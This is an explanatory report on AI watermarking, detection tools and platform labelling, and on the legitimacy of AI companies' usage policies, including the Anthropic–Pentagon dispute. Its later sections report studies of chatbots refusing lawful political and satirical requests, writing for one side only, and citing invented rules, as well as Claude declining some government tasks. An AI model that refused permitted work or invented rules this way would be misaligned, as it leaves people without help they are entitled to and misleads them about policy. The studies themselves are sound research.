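Google tested the watermarking method on nearly 20 million responses from its chatbot, Gemini. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between users who got watermarked text and those who didn't. This is strong evidence that watermarking doesn't make the writing noticeably worse. The ratings don't measure how often a detector would recognise the text after people had edited it and posted it elsewhere.

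For images, SynthID uses one neural network to make changes to the finished image that are too faint to see, and another to detect them. *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains that the mark works with any image model because it is added after generation, which also makes it easy for other companies to adopt. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao have already adopted it, and Apple will soon.

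Google had marked more than 10 billion items by May 2025. PPC Land reports that a year later the total was over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. Anyone can now upload a picture, video or sound clip to Google's detector to check for the mark.

OpenAI adds both a signed manifest and a watermark to its images because the manifest holds more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, OpenAI, 2026). If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive.

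### Guessing without a mark

Companies such as Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai sell software for identifying AI-generated text by its style, which doesn't require a mark in the text or help from the AI provider. Pangram trains a neural network on examples of human and AI writing. GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies through the text.

The best of these detectors have become very good at ordinary cases. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and on AI versions of them. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human writing in every genre, from novels to restaurant reviews, and GPTZero flagged at most 2.4%. RoBERTa, an older free detector, flagged 31% to 78%, depending on the genre. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold to suit these same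 passages, so the results show the detectors at their best.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested June 2026 versions of three AI-text detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, at their default settings. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages as AI-generated, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly all the text AI wrote from a simple prompt. But when a model had five samples of an author's work to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of its passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, they missed about a quarter or more.

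No false flags in 495 passages is an excellent result, but the true rate of false flags could be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, a council would wrongly suspect 120 people in a batch of 20,000 genuine letters. The passages were also by well-known authors and about 500 words long, and a detector might make more mistakes on an anxious resident's short email. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion than either study, arguing that current detectors are neither effective nor robust.

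Detectors can also misclassify human writing as AI-generated. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, about 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors are now obsolete, but newer ones can still misjudge groups whose writing differs from the training examples. A plain or foreign style hardly affects a watermark test, because its false-positive rate depends mainly on random lists that the writer doesn't know.

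False accusations have had serious consequences. The detection service Turnitin gave an AI score of 100% to a history essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York. The university found him guilty of misconduct and rejected his appeal, according to the law firm Steptoe. Newby sued, and in January 2026 a judge ruled that the finding was "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026). Even a score of 100% is an estimate based on style, not a certainty, and the student cannot check how it was reached.

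Image detectors vary just as much. In spring 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested five of them on 15 genuine photographs from the war between the United States and Iran. Two got all 15 right. One labeled six of them fake, an error that could lead people to dismiss real evidence.

Detectors can also mistake a partly artificial picture for a real one. The White House posted an altered photograph of a woman under arrest in Minneapolis, and most of the detectors in The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) labeled it real.

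### Who marks, and who can check

Marking has spread quickly, partly because European law now requires it. *AI Watermarking* (2026) identifies only three companies that were using invisible watermarks as of September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon.

Anthropic marks text from all its main current models and many older ones, using a version of SynthID-Text. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six of the older models may not mark text reliably under some settings. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, OpenAI turned on its textGrain watermark only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, though businesses anywhere that build on its models can opt in. If someone in Scotland used ChatGPT to write 500 objections,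 the text would therefore probably carry no watermark, and a website that specialised in deception would be unlikely to opt in.

The planning officer couldn't easily check the text for a mark anyway. Google's public detector covers pictures, video and sound but not text. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its text detector first. Anthropic limits access to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, plus some businesses that need to check their own output. Restricting access makes it harder for people to keep editing a text until the detector misses it, but it also means that many of the people who receive the text can't use the detector.

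Each company also has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't detect ChatGPT's writing. An officer with access to five detectors would have to run every letter through all of them. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written letters and their errors were unrelated, together they would flag nearly 5%, or almost 1,000 of every 20,000 human-written letters.

Tools for checking pictures are patchy too. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication on digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 large providers of AI tools. Seven appeared to have no public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images its own AI had made.

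### What platforms do with the marks

Most people will never use a tool to check for marks, so they depend on social media platforms to read the marks and display a label. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated pictures and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new items. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 pictures. Some gaps arose because companies use different kinds of mark. Instagram recognised some Meta AI pictures that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, according to IPTC, the body that sets technical standards for news photographs.

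For *Drowning in AI Slop*, researchers uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools in September 2026 and waited a day. Instagram labelled 14 of the 17, TikTok ten and X seven. YouTube, which received only the eight videos, labelled five. The results also varied by tool:

| AI tool | Marks in the files | Uploads that got a label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C2PA, SynthID, visible watermark | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | C2PA | 6 of 7 |
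| CapCut | C2PA, visible watermark | 5 of 7 |
| OpenAI | C2PA, SynthID | 4 of 7 |
| Adobe | C2PA | 4 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Unsigned metadata, visible watermark | 3 of 4 |
| Meta AI | Unsigned metadata | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | C2PA, SynthID | 2 of 3 |
| Luma | Visible watermark only | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | Unsigned metadata, visible watermark | 1 of 7 |

Instagram seems to have improved a lot. In March, when Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, Instagram labelled 14% of the pictures. In September, it labelled all five files from those companies. Five files from one account is a small sample, but such a large change is unlikely to be luck. The table also shows that even well-marked files can go unlabelled. OpenAI's files had both kinds of mark, but the platforms failed to label three of the seven uploads.

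When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original metadata was gone, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools detect had generally survived. A person who saves a video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore unknowingly share it without its credentials.

Those uploads were a best case, because nobody had tried to hide where the files came from. The same researchers also searched the four platforms for posts on subjects such as war and floods and checked a sample by eye. They found 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform's AI label. They may have missed the most convincing fakes, so the true share without a label could be higher.

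### Marks that identify the user

A company could go further and hide an account number in everything its model writes. The council could then learn that one customer had produced all 500 letters. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for social media, in which content would contain user-identifying information that investigators could read if someone misused the content.

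Such a mark would also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee might use a chatbot to edit a complaint about unsafe working conditions, or a dissident might use one to translate a leaflet. Anyone who obtained the key and the customer records, by court order or by theft, could identify them. Governments already request users' data from OpenAI hundreds of times a year, and marked text would give them a new reason to do so.

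The mark could instead replace the account number with a code that only shows whether two texts came from the same account. The council could then group the 500 letters without learning a name, but this would still be risky. If the dissident had ever signed a marked text, the code would connect their name to all their anonymous marked texts.

Anthropic says its text watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat. OpenAI's checking tool doesn't identify who created a file either, according to an OpenAI help page. The companies could reverse these choices, since *SynthID-Image* describes a hidden message that Google can adapt to different models and users.

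Signed records can include the creator's name if the creator wants. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) sets out how people can prove who they are and record their part in making a file. A press photographer may want the credit, but someone who films police violence may not. Including a name is safe only while it remains voluntary, and if platforms came to favour files with names, other creators would be under pressure to identify themselves.

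Even a mark that doesn't name the writer reveals the private fact that they used AI. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own drafts could end up with an AI mark if they use Claude to clean up or translate them. Anthropic replies that light proofreading changes too few words to leave much signal, but accepts that a translation is fully marked because Claude chooses every word.

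### Origin and misuse

Tracing can do only so much about lawful harms, because people also use AI for honest purposes. If a resident writes a sincere objection in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the English version will have as strong a watermark as a letter from an invented retired teacher. Neither a watermark nor a label can show the planning officer which letter is honest. A watermark would also have done little to expose the 70 fake local newspapers, because real newspapers use Claude too and the mark doesn't identify the account.

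Tracing is most useful when someone lies about where content came from. If someone cuts the song out of the generated video of the prime minister and posts the apology as real, a newsroom could upload the clip to Google's detector. A positive result would be strong evidence of a fake, and it might come within minutes, before the clip had spread far. After a negative result, the editors still wouldn't know whether the clip was real.

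A watermark can also give people flooded with AI-generated messages somewhere to complain. If the council sent Anthropic a few suspicious letters and they carried the watermark, Anthropic could search any records it still had for the account that requested them. It could then apply its rule against invented supporters, without the text having to contain anyone's name.

Output from most open-weight models provides no such lead. SynthID-Text changes only how software picks each word from the model's probabilities, and the image version adds its mark after the model has generated the image. Whoever runs the model controls both steps and can leave the mark out. Researchers have tried to train watermarks into the models, but further training can weaken the watermarks. If the 500 letters came from a model on the sender's own laptop, they would probably have no mark.

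## Whether companies should forbid lawful uses

Someone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop has, in practice, only the law to worry about. Everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude must also follow the provider's policy, and most of the prohibitions that Klyman counted in 2024 covered things the law generally allows. Critics object that a private company has no business banning them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

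1. The law marks what a free society has chosen to tolerate.
2. A few AI companies now stand between people and much of what they write and look up.
3. When those companies ban something lawful, the ban works like a law that nobody voted for, no court reviews and nobody has to justify.

If all of this were true, AI companies should forbid only what is illegal. Each premise is true in part.

### What the law leaves alone

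Sometimes judges or legislators have considered a kind of speech and chosen not to restrict it. American courts protect false claims of having received a military medal, and British ministers dropped the "legal but harmful" duties after a long public argument. A company that bans such speech overrides a public decision, at least for its own users.

A lot of conduct is lawful only because nobody has thought about it yet. Until February 2026, a man in Britain could generate a fake nude of a colleague and keep it to himself without committing the offence that now covers this. Parliament had not yet dealt with such pictures, which is different from choosing to tolerate them. A provider that waited for the law to change would have helped to make them.

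Other things are lawful because prosecuting people for them would be cruel or clumsy. Few people want the police to visit a teenager who asks about fasting, but that is no reason for a chatbot to write her a fasting plan. Lawfulness determines what the state may punish, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to help produce something. Newspapers reject letters and printers decline leaflets without being seen as defying Parliament.

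### How much a few companies control

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) note that people increasingly encounter generative AI in email, word processors and search engines, and warn that it could become an "algorithmic gatekeeper" of public debate. An employee whose company supplies a single assistant can't choose a different one.

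Most people whose lawful request is refused by one company can switch to another. Someone who wants help with campaign emails can leave OpenAI for Anthropic, and a novelist writing a love scene may do better moving from Anthropic to OpenAI. But switching helps only to the extent that providers refuse different requests. Suppose each of three models refuses a certain kind of request a third of the time. If their refusals are independent, all three will refuse the same person about 4% of the time. If similar training data has led them to refuse the same requests, the figure could be close to a third.

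Some written rules are nearly universal, such as the bans on misinformation that Klyman found. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama examined the wording of six companies' bans in January 2024 and found that none clearly defined the terms or set out the harm it wanted to prevent. When almost every company has the same vague rule, users have few alternatives apart from open-weight models.

### Declining to write and silencing the writer

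When a government bans a leaflet, the police can seize copies and a court can punish the author, but an author whose chatbot refuses to write the leaflet can still write it without the chatbot and give it to anyone. Because the model would have supplied the words, a provider that refuses is more like a ghostwriter turning down a job than a telephone company cutting off a call. Even Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who think AI companies restrict too much, accept that the companies have their own freedom of expression and no legal duty to follow human rights law. In the United States, a statute that forced companies to have their models write anything lawful that users request might violate the First Amendment.

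This reply works well for the 500 letters from invented residents. It works less well when a person wants to understand an argument, because the company is then withholding information as well as declining a commission. It is also weaker for someone who depends on the tool, such as a resident with little English who may never send an objection without the chatbot's help.

The complaint that companies make these rules without votes, courts or reasons is mostly fair. Users don't elect Anthropic's policy staff. People who lose their accounts can appeal, but usually only to the company that banned them, and someone who gets a refusal can do little more than press a thumbs-down button. The complaint is weaker about reasons, because the companies publish their rules and often explain changes to them.

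Companies also defend their bans by saying that the law is slow. It is, but that justifies a temporary ban better than a permanent one. A rule meant as a stopgap, such as OpenAI's on campaigning, should have a review date. Otherwise the company can keep it even after legislators have considered the matter and decided not to act.

The objection therefore doesn't show that companies should allow everything lawful. It is strongest against a ban that nearly every provider shares on a subject the public has deliberately left open, such as political argument. How much it matters in practice depends on what the models refuse.

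### Two counts of refusals

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ran both of the best-known tests. For the first, published in February 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama tested chatbots from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI. They asked for the main arguments behind controversial statements, and then for Facebook posts supporting and opposing each one. The chatbots declined more than 40% of the prompts, and often wrote for one side of a question but not the other.

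That imbalance is more worrying than the total, because a company whose chatbot writes for only one side of an argument gives that side free help, while a company that stays out of the argument helps neither. The researchers describe this evidence as anecdotal. All the prompts came close to hate speech, and they couldn't tell which of a company's policies had caused a refusal.

For the second study, in 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave eight models lawful prompts about politics, human rights, misinformation and elections. Refusals had fallen since the first study. The models from xAI, Meta and Mistral answered most openly, while Alibaba's was unusually restrictive on sensitive subjects. The companies' written policies had improved less and remained broad and vague.

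The two studies are hard to compare directly because only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in both, and the prompts covered different topics. The first study tested the chatbots on companies' public websites, while the second tested models through the interfaces that software developers use. A consumer app's standing instructions can make refusals slightly more common, so the 2025 results may understate how often ordinary users are refused. The general trend is still believable, because newer models also refuse very few benign requests in their developers' tests.

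Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also ranked the models by "free-speech culture", a score that covered company commitments, openness about training, help for users and answers to prompts. xAI's Grok 4 came first, though no model was rated excellent. A few months later, Grok was editing photographs of real women to show them in bikinis. The study had tested only text, so this doesn't contradict its findings. But such a ranking doesn't measure the harm that a permissive system does, so it isn't enough on its own to choose a policy.

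### Satire about governments

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Suzor explains in *An Export We Don't Want* that in 2026 the Board tested ten AI models from six companies, including Meta, by asking them for satirical poems and protest flyers criticising governments and their leaders. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States either don't have such laws or don't enforce them.

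The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Most of the models ran on servers in the United States, and the requests came from Australia, so the restrictive countries' laws did not obviously apply in either place.

The models' explanations were unhelpful. Some mentioned danger, or said that criticising certain authorities might be illegal. Others cited a supposed rule against criticising any world leader, although the same model would readily generate mockery of a leader in a permissive country. A user who believed the claim of such a rule would misunderstand the company's policy, which is arguably worse than getting no reason.

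When the Board asked for opinions about governments instead, the two groups of countries had similar refusal rates. But the models that answered were more likely to advise against protesting against restrictive governments, often because protest in those countries is risky. That advice may be sensible for a student in Riyadh but is much less useful to an exile in Sydney.

Suzor says that the Board doesn't know the cause, and that carelessness could explain much of the effect without deliberate censorship. The ten countries differ in more than their laws. For instance, English-language training data probably contains far more jokes about American presidents than about Cambodian leaders. One extreme model could also explain part of the 20-point gap, but if every model got the same number of requests, it could account for at most half, even if it refused every request about the restrictive countries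 and none about the others.

If nobody intended these refusals, the complaint about unaccountable rules applies especially to them. Anyone can read and criticise OpenAI's ban on campaigning, but a tendency to refuse that a model acquired in training appears in no policy, and the company itself may not know about it until an outsider counts the refusals.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government made the objection on its own behalf. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

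American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, partly through a special version called Claude Gov. By January 2026 its terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to remove every remaining restriction and use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system can pick a target and attack it without a person deciding.

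Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a separate reason for each refusal. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to be trusted with autonomous weapons, which is a judgement about the product that its maker is well placed to make. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was never written to address. This is the familiar complaint that the law is slow, and acting on it meant that a company would withhold something Congress had not forbidden.

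The department answered that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also doubted that Claude would work when needed. Claude had declined some tasks for government users, including staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An official said Anthropic had proposed that the department phone for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

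Anthropic replied that it can't see, alter or switch off a model once the department is running it, and that the two limits existed only in the contract. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department that he did not object to the operation.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel firms to supply the government. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even outside defence. In early March the defence department formally excluded Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the company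 sued in two courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what counts as a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to disrupt or deny its use |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the government by two votes to one |
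| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but found that it had gone much further to make an example of a critic. She saw little sign that officials really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, after the formal designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

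The appeals court applied a more broadly worded law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk, because Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. Anthropic can't alter a model once it is deployed, but the military will need newer versions, and Anthropic shapes each of those. *Bot Mutiny* quotes the opinion as saying that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

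Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive tampering and didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Clearinghouse's database of lawsuits still listed the case as open in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November Morse thought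 a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

At the start of December 2026, the exclusion upheld in Washington therefore still kept Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling had removed the wider measures, but Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Even if Anthropic wins later, it may not get the military work back. By September, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

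The Pentagon is poorly placed to complain of dependence on one company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. An elected government has a better claim than most customers to decide how it uses a tool, and a supplier's veto over military operations would be hard to defend. But the government could satisfy that claim by buying elsewhere. If the appeals court's reading survives, a company will still be free to decline lawful work for the military, but it will risk an official label that deters other customers.

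### Exceptions for government customers

Both companies' current policies can allow governments to do things that others may not. Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adjust its restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. This exception could matter a great deal because the standard policy bans weapons development, battlefield management, predictive policing and tracking people without their consent.

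OpenAI's rule depends on the type of use. Its November 2026 policy requires the company's approval for national security and law enforcement work, so a private firm building software for detectives would need approval too. Anthropic's wording instead depends on whether the customer is a government.

In both cases the company decides, and it can decide differently for two governments with the same legal powers. Some flexibility is reasonable. A health ministry may need to discuss pathogens in detail, and the trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention arose partly because the agency used the version of Claude meant for everyone.

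But the exceptions are hard to reconcile with the usual defence of these policies, that some uses are too harmful to assist. Tracking someone without consent is still harmful when the police do it, though a warrant and a court may make it easier to control. The public also has trouble finding out what the companies have agreed to. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on military records about Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that The Intercept, an American news site, had to sue to obtain. A company that publishes its rules for ordinary users could also publish at least a summary of its rules for government ministries.

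### Borrowing from human rights law

Critics of the companies have proposed several ways to make private rules more legitimate. One is to judge those rules by Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows a state to restrict expression only through clear rules, only for a recognised purpose such as protecting other people's rights, and only as far as necessary.

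In 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama assessed the six companies' policies against the treaty. They found the rules on misinformation and hate speech too vague, and the hate speech rules broader than their purpose required. The 2025 study found that policies still weren't firmly grounded in human rights standards. Outsiders have used this remedy to assess the policies, but it hasn't yet changed them much.

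The test helps separate good bans from bad ones. A rule against inventing supporters would probably pass, because it is fairly clear, protects the public from deception and leaves every real resident free to object. OpenAI's ban on individualised campaign messages might well fail the last part of the test, because a ban on deceptive messages would prevent much of the harm and still let an honest candidate write to 50 voters.

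But the treaty binds states, and a state that bans a text restricts its author more than a chatbot that refuses to draft it. Companies could therefore reasonably ask the same questions and accept somewhat weaker answers. The test also doesn't establish how much harm is enough to justify a restriction, which is the main disagreement.

### Reasons, appeals and audits

Anthropic narrowed its ban on political persuasion partly because users complained, and some appeals against account bans succeed. But neither complaints nor appeals help much when the model refuses a request from a user who hasn't been banned.

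A better refusal message would name the rule that applied. This is feasible when a classifier blocks a reply, because the system can identify the category that the classifier matched. It is harder when the model declines, because training may have produced the refusal without any single rule behind it, and the Oversight Board's results show how unreliable a model's own explanation can be. The company might then have to admit that it doesn't know the reason and offer to have someone review the refusal.

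Anthropic lets security researchers and life scientists apply for access with adjusted safeguards. A historian of propaganda or a charity that treats eating disorders could benefit from a similar process, though checking who qualifies takes staff time and would favour applicants backed by institutions.

Outside auditors can do a good deal without anyone's permission. The Future of Free Speech and the Oversight Board needed only ordinary access to the models, and others could repeat their tests on every new release. Refusals fell between the two Future of Free Speech studies, but it is unknown whether the first study contributed. Finding the cause of a pattern requires the companies' cooperation. Suzor wants companies to disclose how they train and test their models, and when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced an answer. Disclosing such influence would be the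 most useful to an ordinary user and probably the most awkward for a company that sells in many countries.

### User filters and public votes

Keller's idea of letting people choose their own filters could also apply to chatbots. Parts of it already exist, since companies that build on a model can add their own instructions and enforce their own rules with a classifier that reads a written policy. With such filters, an adult who wants dark fiction and a parent who wants none could use the same model without arguing about a common standard.

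As on social media, though, filters suit content that bothers only the person who sees it. A provider would still need some fixed rules against harm to third parties and vulnerable users, and most of the disputed bans concern those harms.

Public input is one response to the complaint that nobody voted on companies' rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. That model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias on a standard test. About half of the public's principles overlapped with the company's. The method proved workable, but participants considered only how a model should behave and had no power over the usage policy.

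Anyone who raises the original objection should also worry that a panel might vote to ban the arguments an unpopular minority most needs help to make. Free societies protect some speech precisely because most people dislike it. It would be safer for the company to ask the public to choose among rules that have already passed the necessity test, and to publish its reasons whenever it overrules their choice.
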